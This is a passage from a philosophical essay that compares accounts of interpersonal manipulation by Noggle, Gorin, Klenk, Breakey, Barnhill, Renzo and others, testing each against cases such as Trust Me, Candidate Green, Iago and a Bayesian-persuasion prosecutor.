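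One could answer that Jacques should never have believed that a life without God isn't worth living. This suggests a still broader reading, on which the job of reason is to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whatever they happen to believe. James then does subvert Jacques's reason, because he exploits a mistake that Jacques had already made. (Mills's definition would need a small amendment to cover this, as Gorin points out, because James never presented God's non-existence as a good reason for suicide.)

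Gorin answers this last reading by reversing Mills's remark that a bad reason can serve a manipulator as well as a good one. Someone who cares only about the effect of a reason will use a good one whenever a good one works best. He gives two examples:

- In Trust Me, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. So that you will believe it, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising other people who lie. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie.
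- In Global Warming, Candidate Green is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and she knows that she would lose if she made this central to her campaign. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues persuasively for them whether or not she supports them, and wins. Then she starts cutting emissions aggressively, which most of her voters oppose.

Gorin adds that the popular policies may also have been the right ones. If so, Green's voters did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons, just as you did when you took the man's advice. Gorin thinks you and the voters were still manipulated.

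### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

In Futile Treatment, the doctor has already decided not to provide the treatment, so Ms Jackson has nothing to refuse, a point Gorin mentions only in a note. She misjudges the risk and also wrongly believes that the decision is hers. A cleaner case would be a surgeon who will do whatever the patient chooses, but who quotes the 90 per cent survival rate because she thinks he should have the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation cites some evidence that patients are more likely to agree when the figure is given as a survival rate.

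Some people defend the surgeon by saying that she has to give either the survival rate or the death rate, and that even if she gives both, one must come first. The encyclopedia entry replies with an example about a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. That seems right, but the surgeon may have chosen the survival rate because she thinks the death rate would scare the patient more than it should, and Jones has no comparable reason for bumping his rival.

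Framing isn't a strong objection to accounts based on mistakes. The two figures carry the same information, so a patient who would accept the operation after hearing one and refuse it after hearing the other must be weighing the risk badly in at least one case. Noggle can say that Ms Jackson's doctor tried to make her give the deaths more weight than she should. Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator thinks the resulting behaviour is right. But Noggle's ideals apply to beliefs, desires and emotions, and a person can try to distort someone's beliefs to improve her behaviour, as the paternalistic adviser does when he exaggerates the poverty of old age.

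Another of Gorin's framing cases is harder to classify. A severely depressed patient can't bring herself to make the decision that her own considered judgment supports, so her doctor picks the framing that gets her to make it. Gorin calls this manipulation but doesn't think it is even *pro tanto* wrong, because the patient isn't responding to reasons well enough and the doctor is steering her towards what she has reason to do by her own standards. Noggle could deny that it is manipulation, since the doctor is correcting a distortion, as his therapist does. Massimo Renzo's definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, suggests that it is manipulation. Renzo thinks a manipulator may induce someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason, and the wording of a statistic is a poor reason for the patient's decision.

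### Bad characters

Trust Me and Global Warming pose the real challenge, because it is hard to find anything wrong with the listener's reasoning. One reply is that these cases don't involve manipulation and only show what sort of people the man and the candidate are.

Gorin thinks that if you read the man's journal a year later and discovered his plan, it would be perfectly reasonable to conclude that he had been manipulating you. But you could also conclude that he was a dreadful person who had prepared to deceive you and never did it. Similarly, someone who buys a ladder for a burglary but never carries it out hasn't burgled anyone. Marcia Baron's work is compatible with this reply, because she treats manipulativeness as a vice, an excess in how and how much a person tries to influence others. A person can have the vice without manipulating anybody on a particular occasion.

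The reply fits the case of the strategic adviser, who gave his client a good reason and would have given a bad one if necessary. It fits Trust Me less well, because the man wanted you to trust him and you did, so his plan had already affected you before he left. It hardly fits Global Warming, because Green's voters got a policy that most of them opposed.

Even so, Green seems manipulative mainly because she let people vote for her without realising how much she cared about emissions. Her attitude to her popular policies can't be the whole problem, since a politician who adopts popular policies to win office and then carries them out is doing more or less what elections are supposed to make politicians do. Without her further plan, it would be harder to say that she had manipulated anyone.

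### Hidden intentions

Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), which defends Noggle against Gorin, argues that manipulators always hide their intentions. If so, Gorin's cases do involve a mistake. Green's voters are wrong about her priorities, and you are wrong about why the man is being so helpful. Because Bělohrad thinks this makes all manipulation deceptive, he also concludes that we should presume it morally wrong.

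Shlomo Cohen divides the argument into two steps, that manipulators are never open about their intentions and that this lack of openness counts as deception. He rejects both.

The guilt-tripping mother and the nagging teenager count against the first step. *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield, 2020) proposes a weaker condition, on which a manipulator uses methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. This fits one of Whitfield's examples, a lobbying group that makes its marketing material look like a utility bill to get people's attention. It doesn't fit the teenager, who couldn't plausibly deny that he wants a phone and has no need to.

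Bělohrad answers such cases by saying that people who see through an influence and still can't resist it are being coerced. Cohen rejects this because a man sued after an affair could then defend himself by proving that someone had seduced him openly. Cohen also describes the sales representatives whom drug companies send to visit doctors, often choosing them because they are attractive. The doctors know what the representatives want, but a little flattering attention still affects what they prescribe, or the companies would presumably stop paying for it. Nobody would say that the representatives coerce the doctors.

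(Cohen's other example of open manipulation is less convincing. Some patients improve on placebo pills even when their doctor has told them that the pills are placebos. But a patient who knowingly takes a dummy pill in the hope of feeling better seems to be cooperating with the doctor.)

Cohen objects to the second step on the grounds that people don't generally owe each other an account of their motives, as he illustrated with Nicole's shelf. Following Thomas Carson, Cohen holds that withholding information is deceptive only if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. He thinks a general duty to reveal our intentions would violate our privacy.

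Cohen's objection to the first step is enough to defeat Bělohrad's claim about *all* manipulation.

 

But a defender of Noggle can do without that claim and show only that there is a mistake in each case where someone seems to manipulate with good reasons. The nagging teenager isn't such a case, because he wears his parents down without giving them any new reason to think that a phone would be good for him. Gorin's cases even meet Cohen's stricter condition for deception. Voters clearly expect a candidate to tell them what she mainly intends to do. The man in Trust Me criticises liars to look honest, which goes beyond keeping quiet about his plan.

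These people mostly stop seeming manipulative if we imagine them being open about their purposes. If Green announces that she chose her other policies because they polled well and that her real concern is emissions, anyone who still votes for her has no complaint. The camping trip from Barnhill's example is perhaps the closest to an exception, since your partner's purpose is obvious and you end up with a good reason to go. But your partner created that reason by getting the children excited, rather than just pointing out one you already had.

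A false belief about the speaker's intentions may also make no difference to what the listener does. It does make a difference in Trust Me, because you wouldn't trust the man if you knew his plan. But it doesn't seem to in Lucrative Suicide. Jacques may not realise that his cousin James is thinking of the money, but James's greed doesn't make his argument against God's existence any weaker.

Jacques also mistakenly believes that a life without God isn't worth living. On Noggle's account, James manipulates him if James thinks this belief is mistaken and is trying to make Jacques want something he has no reason to want. But suppose James shares the belief and also thinks the arguments are sound. Then Jacques makes no mistake that matters by James's standards. Many people would still say that James manipulated him, though it is hard to know how much of that would be a reaction to the horror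 of what James did. If James had only wanted Jacques to stop giving a tenth of his income to the church, so that there would be more to inherit, it would be much less certain that he manipulated Jacques.

### Reasons the speaker doesn't accept

The political theorist Keith Dowding places the fault in the speaker's insincerity. According to the encyclopedia entry, his ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy forbid people to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. The candidate in Election doesn't meet these conditions, because he quotes Scripture without believing it.

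Defence lawyers seem to fail it too. A lawyer who thinks her client is guilty still has to offer the jury reasons to acquit, and she may find none of them convincing. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, replace the original test with two weaker conditions, which they regard as jointly necessary and sufficient for influence that isn't manipulative:

- *Suitable Reasons:* the speaker must regard the reasons she offers as supporting her claim, even if she has other reasons for rejecting it.
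- *Testimonial Honesty:* she must intend to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide information that bears on her intentions.

The lawyer can now say that the only witness was fifty metres away in the dark. She thinks this is some reason for doubt, even if she has no doubt herself. She would fail the first condition if she relied on an argument she thought worthless. It is less clear that she meets the second condition, because she may be keeping quiet about damaging facts. The natural reply is that the jurors know what a defence lawyer is for, so she isn't hiding her intentions from them. But this doesn't show that anything a lawyer does to win is acceptable. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to the philosopher Sophie Gibert, objects to her using legal advocacy as an example of manipulation that isn't wrong, on the grounds that the moral status of such tactics is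 very much in dispute.

A different problem arises when a teacher who thinks exams are a waste of time gets a bored pupil to study by telling him truthfully that the topic will be in the exam. This wouldn't move her, but it is a good reason for him, since he wants to pass. To avoid calling her manipulative, we have to ask whether she thinks it is a good reason for the pupil, rather than whether it would move her. The problem doesn't arise if she presents an argument she rejects so that her students can learn to criticise it, because she isn't trying to persuade them of its conclusion.

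That is a sensible reading, but it makes the test very similar to Mills's definition, with the same gap. The man in Trust Me thinks his advice is good for you, and David thinks the people at the party could help Dina's career. Dowding and Oprea can still condemn the man in Trust Me, but only because he hides information about his intentions, which is the same explanation Bělohrad gives.

Under the two conditions, whether citing a true statistic is manipulative also depends on what the speaker thinks of it. Dowding and Oprea discuss a letter in which the British tax office told late payers, truthfully, that nine out of ten people pay on time. The letter increased the payment rate by 4.5 per cent. They think it was probably not manipulative, but that this depends partly on whether the officials considered other people's punctuality a suitable reason to pay. If the officials thought it was no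 reason at all and knew only that mentioning it worked, the letter would have been manipulative.

### Leaving out a true fact

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) gives an example of a speaker who, unlike the suspicious speakers so far, has no ulterior motive. Anna is discussing abortion with Bob and wants to convince him of her strong pro-choice position, which she believes is true and well supported. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of that position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she deliberately avoids mentioning them.

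Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions. The speaker (1) aims to persuade the listener of something that she (2) believes to be true and rationally justified. She (3) knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it, and (4) deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him. The listener (5) has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

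These conditions exclude much ordinary selectiveness. Anna isn't manipulating Bob if she leaves facts out because she runs out of time after making her best points, or because she knows he has already heard those facts. She also isn't manipulating him if she considers the facts a red herring and skips them only to save time, without caring which side he ends up on.

The fifth condition explains why roles matter. Judges tell jurors that some evidence will be kept from them, and customers expect a salesman to dwell on what is good about his product. Breakey thinks listeners have less reason to complain in such cases, because they know to look elsewhere for the other side. The difficult cases involve a speaker with two roles. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect her to tell you about a model's faults, while she thinks it is obvious that she is at work. A doctor who recommends a treatment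 may likewise see himself as an advocate for it, but he also needs the patient's informed consent.

Teachers of young children often leave out true facts that would confuse the children. Breakey accepts that this can meet his definition, but he doesn't think it wrong, partly because children have a weaker claim to make up their own minds. He prefers to call it "rational curation". He is much less willing to accept it with adults. Stephen John has argued that climate scientists needn't be open about how science works in practice, since laypeople have an idealised picture of it and will lose confidence in sound results if they see the reality. Breakey objects that this would be large-scale rational manipulation.

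Anna is a problem for Noggle's account, on which whether she manipulates Bob depends on her own standards. She thinks the facts she leaves out are irrelevant and would mislead him, so by those standards she is trying to *prevent* a mistake. She may not meet Dowding and Oprea's conditions for manipulation either, if she is the one who decides which information is relevant. Breakey instead asks what Bob would consider relevant.

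But Bob probably believes, wrongly, that Anna has told him everything she knows that he would want to consider. Breakey points out that persuaders usually present themselves as frank and well informed, because this makes them more convincing. Bob may also be more confident in his new opinion than he should be, since he can't defend it against facts he has never come across. If Anna encourages him to think that she has been frank, she is deceiving him about that. If he assumed it without her encouragement, it is less clear that she has manipulated him at all.

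### Where the mistake has gone

Gorin's cases refute any definition that requires the manipulator to offer bad reasons, including Mills's as she stated it. They also refute the idea that a manipulated person must reach the wrong conclusion. But they don't refute the broader claim that manipulation involves some mistake, because the listeners in Trust Me and Global Warming are mistaken about the speaker. Noggle can count both cases as manipulation without changing his definition, since the man and the candidate are each trying to maintain listeners' false beliefs about the speaker's intentions.

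If this defence is right, identifying manipulation in these cases requires examining the speaker's purpose, because the mistake is about that purpose. Checking the advice or the policies would not reveal the mistake, since all of them may be sound.

It is also hard to tell whether the false belief makes these cases manipulation or is only something the manipulator needs in order to succeed. Removing the concealment to see whether the manipulation remains doesn't settle this in Trust Me, because if the man announced his plan, you would stop trusting him and there would be no influence left to judge. People disagree most about the cases in which the influence could survive such openness. For example, the strategic adviser's client may know all about the commission and still buy the fund because of its record. If the adviser is manipulating this client, a false belief can't be what makes it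 manipulation.

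## Manipulation as indifference to the listener's reasons

Someone who thinks the strategic adviser manipulates even a client who knows about the commission can explain this by the adviser's attitude to the client's reasons. The fund's record is a good reason to buy, but the adviser mentions it only because it will persuade the client.

Claudia Mills described this attitude in 1995, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin's cases are counterexamples to her definition of manipulation but not to this remark, because good reasons can also be used as levers, as they are by the man in Trust Me and the candidate in Global Warming.

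In 2018 Gorin proposed that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even when the person being influenced reasons well. One thing tracks another if it would change if the other did, as a working thermometer's reading changes with the temperature. Candidate Green's arguments don't track her voters' reasons, because she would have argued for other policies if those had been more popular, regardless of their merits.

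The encyclopedia's objection is that philosophers mean several things by "reasons", including what would really benefit a person and what she believes would benefit her. Gorin's proposal is hard to assess until we know which kind of reasons manipulation fails to track. "Deliberately" is also a little strong for Green, who sets out to win and neglects her voters' reasons in the process. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, bases his account of manipulation on this kind of neglect.

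### Hidden influence

Klenk wanted to improve on the view, popular in the ethics of technology, that manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued for this view in 2019. They call an influence hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. Klenk points out in *(Online) Manipulation* that they also require success, so on their view a target who sees what is going on hasn't been manipulated.

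Their view offers a way out of what Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. Suppose a woman sees exactly how someone is influencing her. If she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. That seems to leave no room for manipulation, unless manipulation is hidden while persuasion and coercion are open.

But some manipulation is open. Klenk borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He says it to make her feel guilty, and she cancels. In a case from Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he doesn't hide what he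 is trying to do. She relapses and loses the promotion. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who doesn't plan to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes too much depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what the buyer's colleagues would think if they saw him in that car. If the buyer sees through this, the view implies that the salesman hasn't manipulated him. Klenk thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what he does. He adds that the view encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks, when they should restrain the people who use them.

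The salesman is less of a problem than Klenk suggests. A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that he tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. "Deceive" also requires success, and we can still blame someone for trying to deceive. Klenk considers redefining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but notes that Susser and his colleagues reject this. Adams's case can't be explained as a failed attempt, because he doesn't try to hide anything.

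### From "careless" to "indifferent"

In the same paper, Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A person, M, aims to manipulate another person, S, if and only if:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by means of some method; and
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

Adams plainly meets both conditions. Klenk thinks Mike does too, but this is less clear. In Barnhill's story, Mike believes Janice *ought* to feel guilty for worrying her parents. If he thinks their fear is a good reason to stay at home, telling her about it may be his way of showing her that reason. He meets the second condition only if he would have said the same thing without caring whether it showed her anything.

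The second condition concerns whether the method reveals reasons, so M can meet it while caring a great deal whether S has any. Parents often want a small child to do what is good for her, and choose whatever method will get her to do it. The paternalistic adviser likewise thinks his client has excellent reasons to save, but he exaggerates the poverty of old age because exaggeration works, so he manipulates the client.

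In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to act, think or feel as her reasons support, *because* she recognises those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, just as an argument can, so the account doesn't rule out every appeal to feeling.

In this paper he calls manipulation "negligent" influence, and argues that Noggle is wrong to define it as influence intended to cause a mistake. His example is the manager of a school cafeteria who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants pupils to eat salad. The salad's position is a poor reason to eat it, but getting pupils to choose for a poor reason is a side effect rather than his aim.

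Klenk has a better example for this purpose, about a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents. They protest angrily, as he hoped, and their protests put off undecided voters. Anger is a fitting response to sexist remarks, so it is hard to say what mistake he wanted his opponents to make. Noggle could say that the politician manipulates only the undecided voters, if they judge the protesters by their tone. But the opponents would surely feel manipulated too. The defence that worked for Gorin's cases, that the listeners are mistaken about the speaker's intentions, may not work here, because the opponents may know what the politician is doing and be angry anyway.

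Klenk rejects a rival account, close to one of Gorin's, on which the manipulator doesn't care whether the *change* he wants is reasonable for the other person. Klenk objects that this would allow us to influence people only for their own good or for mutual benefit. Someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past. Klenk thinks we may want people to do things simply because it suits us, as long as we try to influence them by showing them their own reasons to do those things.

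Klenk later replaced "careless" and "negligent" with "indifferent". In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he explains that "careless" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care but lack concern for revealing reasons to the target. He now defines manipulation as influence that has a goal, where the aim of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain the choice of means. This wording also lets him apply the account to software, which may have a function without intending anything.

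All of these definitions are about the manipulator. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, gives a separate account of *being* manipulated, on which someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it.

### Two readings

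Under Klenk's first definition, a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons. Under the 2024 definition, he does not choose his method for its ability to reveal them. Klenk treats these as the same idea, and they usually give the same result, but a person can meet one without the other.

A fundraiser might refuse on principle to send any letter that doesn't give people a real reason to donate. A dozen letters pass her test, and she sends the one that brings in the most money. She considered whether her letter reveals reasons, so by the first definition she isn't manipulating anyone. By the second, the answer depends on which choice we are explaining. Her principle explains why she sent a letter that gives a real reason, but only the money explains why she chose that one over the other eleven.

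Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by asking what the influencer would have done if the method had *not* revealed reasons. The meditation app Headspace sends its users messages called "Mindful Moments". If its designers would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to be mindful, say because they keep people using the app, the messages are manipulative. (Klenk says that the answer "no" shows manipulation, but he must mean "yes", since designers who would have dropped the messages evidently do care.)

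The *Interpersonal Manipulation* paper turns this test into a formal condition and adds another. To avoid manipulating S, an influencer must satisfy both:

- if a method had not revealed S's reasons to her, the influencer would have chosen a different one;
- if the influencer had chosen a given method, it would have revealed reasons to S.

Klenk adds the second condition because of Mr Spock, the relentlessly logical officer in *Star Trek*. Suppose you can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs. Every method you have reveals reasons, so you can't fail the first condition, yet Klenk thinks you could still manipulate Spock. The second condition doesn't seem to help, because whichever proof you choose will reveal reasons too. It also wrongly classes some people as manipulators. A doctor may choose the clearest explanation she can think of and find that her patient still doesn't follow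 it. Her method hasn't revealed any reasons to him, so she fails the second condition.

The 2024 definition avoids both problems. The doctor isn't manipulating, because she chose her explanation to reveal reasons, even though it didn't work. You manipulate Spock if you send him a proof only because proofs move him.

### The manipulator and the bullshitter

Klenk says in his 2022 chapter that manipulation is more like bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, than like lying, because the manipulator's fault is a lack of care. The comparison is helpful, but more limited than he suggests.

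Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, while Klenk's manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows the listener her reasons. Ms Jackson's doctor made sure that his 10 per cent figure was accurate, but he chose it because it would put her off the treatment, so he fits only Klenk's description. The careless adviser fits both, since he hasn't checked his claim and makes it because it sells the fund. This favours Klenk's account over Noggle's, which has trouble explaining how the adviser manipulates anyone. A pundit who is only filling airtime may be bullshitting without manipulating, if he isn't trying to get his audience to do or think anything in particular.

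Frankfurt also requires concealment. Klenk doesn't, and adding that condition would exclude Adams. Klenk thinks people can bullshit or manipulate in any context, so even bantering friends can manipulate each other. That doesn't fit Frankfurt's bull session, where the talk is innocent because of the shared understanding. For Klenk, the context affects only whether the manipulation is wrong.

Klenk's account differs most from Frankfurt's over liars. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) describes a fraudster who sends a parent a message that seems to come from a child in distress. The fraudster wants the money and would use any other method that worked as well. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk adds that we rarely meet an "Augustinian" fraudster, who deceives for the sake of deceiving. Nearly all liars are therefore indifferent in Klenk's sense, and his account doesn't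 separate them from other indifferent speakers as Frankfurt separates liars from bullshitters. It also shares one of the problems with Noggle's account. Smith says "No clue!" to get rid of a passer-by and doesn't care about her reasons, so on this account he manipulates her.

### Interviews, labels and jokes

Someone who wears a suit to a job interview wants the panel to think well of him. He would wear something else if it made a better impression, and the suit tells the panel very little about what he will be like at work. He seems to be manipulating them, by Klenk's definition.

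Klenk accepts that his account counts a great deal as manipulation, including many ordinary sales. In *(Online) Manipulation* he replies that "manipulation" needn't be a term of criticism, so calling something manipulative leaves open whether it is wrong. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he adds that manipulation is wrong when the norms of the situation call for persuasion. Lovers may often manipulate each other innocently, and so may parents with small children, though parents should explain themselves more as the children grow up. Wearing a suit to an interview is presumably innocent too, since nobody expects clothes to give reasons.

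This reply is coherent, but makes it harder for Klenk to criticise his rivals. In the 2024 paper on generative AI, he rejects the view that manipulation is whatever lies between persuasion and coercion, partly because dressing for an interview "does not look like manipulation". But if the word is neutral, his rivals can call this manipulation as easily as he can, and if it isn't, the example counts against his own account too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a neutral definition still doesn't explain what distinguishes the wrongful cases.

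Klenk set out to distinguish coercion from manipulation, but the account led him to conclude in *(Online) Manipulation* that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, with force added. *Interpersonal Manipulation* keeps them further apart, pointing out that a coercer needs his victim to have a good reason to comply, which a credible threat provides.

Some other cases depend on whether the speaker is trying to influence anyone. Suppose a shop assistant reads out an accurate label because her manager told her to. If she has no interest in what the customer does next, she doesn't meet Klenk's first condition and isn't manipulating him. But if she wants him to be satisfied and go away, and would have read out whatever was printed there, she meets both conditions, even though she has only given him accurate information that he may need.

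A joke may not count as manipulation under Klenk's definition, because a funny joke in a sense gives people a reason to be amused, and a comedian usually wants them to see what is funny. Recorded laughter gives them no such reason, and it doesn't seem absurd to call it manipulative. Warnings are a harder case for the definition. A passenger who sees a lorry pulling out may scream to make the driver brake at once. She doesn't care whether he brakes because he has seen the lorry or because she startled him. Klenk mentions a passenger's shouted warning as an obviously innocent influence, but his definition seems to count this scream as manipulation.

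Klenk is unsure whether one such case is manipulation. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and there are good reasons to, but Bart trusts only sources that favour Donald Trump. Bart also loves donkeys and believes that anyone associated with them should hold office, so Kelly appeals to that belief, since the donkey is the symbol of Biden's party. Klenk uses the case against Noggle's account, which counts it as manipulation. But Kelly chose this appeal because it would work on Bart, so Klenk's own account seems to count it as manipulation too.

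One way to narrow the account would be to require once again that manipulation be hidden. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) tries to combine the two views. It keeps the idea that the manipulator hides something important and adds that he may neglect to consider how his methods affect the target. If manipulation had to be both hidden and careless, the passenger's scream would no longer count, but neither would Adams's treatment of Wilson, which is the sort of case that led Klenk to reject the hidden-influence view. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk says that avoiding classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative remains a key challenge. The shop assistant and the passenger suggest that his account also classes too many people as manipulative.

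### Schemers

Iago doesn't seem indifferent to Othello's reasons. He studies what Othello will take as evidence, and he has to keep Othello from finding out how Cassio got the handkerchief. He would reject any method that might show Othello the truth.

Klenk replies in his 2022 chapter that Iago was "scheming, clever, and highly deliberate" but still negligent about Othello's reasons. Iago cared whether Othello saw those reasons only insofar as it affected what Othello did. If the truth about Desdemona had been enough to ruin Othello, Iago could have told it.

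That is plausible about Iago's ultimate aims, but it doesn't fit the wording of the first definition. Someone who carefully avoids every method that would reveal the truth isn't *disregarding* what his methods reveal. The 2024 definition does cover Iago, since he didn't choose the handkerchief to show Othello his reasons, and it also covers the rare fraudster who deceives for pleasure. But it covers them because they lack a good aim, and people who lack one may be either indifferent or hostile to the listener's reasons. "Indifference" describes only the first group, so the new word still isn't quite right.

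Noggle, in his encyclopedia entry, sees a similarity between Klenk's view and accounts based on trickery. On his reading, Klenk's manipulator is negligent about whether he is getting someone to change for a bad reason or for no reason. This reading fits the careless adviser naturally, but it fits Candidate Green less well, since she may know that her voters are responding to good reasons.

### Caring about reasons because they work

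Frankfurt's defenders had difficulty with people who care about truth only for an ulterior motive, and Klenk has the same difficulty with people who care about reasons that way. Green makes sure that her arguments are good because good arguments win votes. If that is enough concern for her voters' reasons, then on Klenk's account she isn't manipulating them, although he wants to say that she is.

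His answer is that manipulators never care about revealing reasons as a final end, meaning for its own sake. By this standard Green is a manipulator, but some innocent people seem to be manipulators too. Suppose a surgeon explains an operation thoroughly only because the law requires her patients to understand what they are agreeing to. She would never replace the explanation with a reassuring smile, because a smile wouldn't meet the requirement. Her motive isn't admirable, but it would be odd to say that she manipulates her patients by giving them a thorough explanation.

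Klenk can avoid some of these results by separating the goal from the method. Rick may have any goal, including getting Valerie's money for his charity, as long as he wants her to give because she sees a reason to. But this doesn't help with the surgeon, whose only reason for choosing a method that helps her patients understand is that the law requires it.

Klenk has tentatively suggested a weaker requirement. The aim of revealing reasons must be one of the causes of the choice, though not necessarily the only or main one, so that the person would choose the same way in a range of other circumstances. The surgeon seems to pass, because she would go on explaining even if flattery became more effective. The strategic adviser and Green fail, because they would switch methods as soon as another worked better. The ambitious scientist and Carson's politician differ in a similar way, since the scientist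 uses the truth as a guide and the politician treats it only as a constraint.

But almost anyone will stop explaining if the circumstances change enough. The surgeon would presumably skip the explanation if her patient were bleeding to death, and a less conscientious colleague might skip it when the clinic is running late. Other surgeons could fall anywhere between these two. Klenk holds that a person either manipulates or doesn't, so he would have to say how readily a surgeon must give up explaining to count as manipulative.

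## Manipulation as influence for ends the listener does not share

On one view, a manipulator gets another person to serve an aim that the other person doesn't share. A surgeon who explains an operation only because the law requires it may not care about her patient's reasons, but they both want the operation to go well. The strategic adviser wants a commission, and his client has no interest in whether he gets one. This may be what bothers people about him.

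Patricia Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) starts with Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer, who has to whitewash a fence but would rather be with his friends. He pretends to enjoy the job so much that they pay him to let them take over. Greenspan points out that the friends know what whitewashing a fence involves. Tom misleads them about his enthusiasm, but they pick up the feeling from him rather than treating his opinion as a reason. She thinks the main difference from ordinary cases of catching someone's mood is that Tom planned it "to achieve an end they otherwise would not share".

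This can mean several things. Tom's friends come to no harm, so he doesn't seem to act against their interests. They wouldn't have painted the fence if he had left them alone, so in a sense he does act against their will. And he wants a finished fence, which they don't care about. Philosophers have used each of these ideas to define manipulation.

### Interests, will and ends

Anne Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds a condition about self-interest to an account like Noggle's. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them in a way that is typically not in her self-interest, or is likely not to be in the present context. This seems to exclude mistakes that do people good. If you tell a nervous friend just before a speech that she is a natural public speaker,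 she may briefly overrate herself, but the mistake is useful to her.

The clause doesn't mention what the manipulator wants. Because of the word "typically", it can also cover a lapse that turns out well. The paternalistic adviser leaves his client too frightened of a poor old age. People who are more frightened than the facts warrant usually decide badly, so the adviser counts as manipulating his client even though this client gains. This fits Barnhill's view that we can manipulate people for their own good. But whether the adviser counts as a manipulator depends on how we describe the lapse, and the definition doesn't specify which description to use. Too much fear is usually bad for people, but too much fear of poverty may well be good for people who save too little.

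Someone also has to judge what a person's interests are. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call several sales practices manipulative in *Phishing for Phools*. According to the encyclopedia entry, Sarah Skwire suspects they do so because consumers make choices that the economists consider irrational, and she accuses them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. It might be safer to ask what the consumers themselves would have chosen.

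The second half of Goodin's test does this by requiring that the influence be contrary to the target's putative will. Whitfield's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is similar but depends on what the manipulator believes. The manipulator tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he takes her will to be. On this definition, a man who wrongly thinks he is helping a colleague do what she already meant to do is not manipulating her.

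Neither Goodin nor Whitfield defines manipulation by the person's will alone. If her putative will is what she would have decided if left alone, anyone who changes her mind acts against it. Rick does this when he gives Valerie moral reasons to donate money she had meant to keep. Goodin can still deny that Rick manipulates her because Rick doesn't deceive her, and Whitfield can deny it because Rick doesn't obscure his intentions. We could instead take her will to be what she would decide after thinking clearly, and then Rick may be helping her to follow it. But in that case, someone who used a guilt trip to get the same donation would also be helping her to follow it.

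In work from 2025 that the encyclopedia entry quotes, Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentional interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, meant to make her fall short, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Her ability to deliberate and act on her conclusions, which Renzo calls practical agency, keeps working throughout because the manipulator needs it. Iago's plan, for example, depends on Othello himself treating the handkerchief as evidence and deciding what to do about it. Renzo writes that the victim's agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself", and the victim ends up pursuing the manipulator's ends. Mele's dean, who resorts to brainwashing, does something different and probably worse, since he does not need his victim's judgment.

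### A prosecutor who reports everything

In all these cases the manipulator does something suspicious besides having his own ends. Tom feigns his enthusiasm, and Iago invents the affair. To find out how much the ends matter, it helps to have a case in which the speaker's ends differ from the listener's and almost everything else is in order. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe one. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, and she considers it equally bad to convict an innocent person and to acquit a guilty one. Both of them start out thinking that there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if that chance reaches 50 per cent. (At exactly 50 per cent she has no preference, and the economists assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants.)

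The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. By law he must report the full outcome. The judge knows what he chose and that he wanted as many convictions as possible. He therefore can't lie to her, withhold an unfavorable result, or hide his motive.

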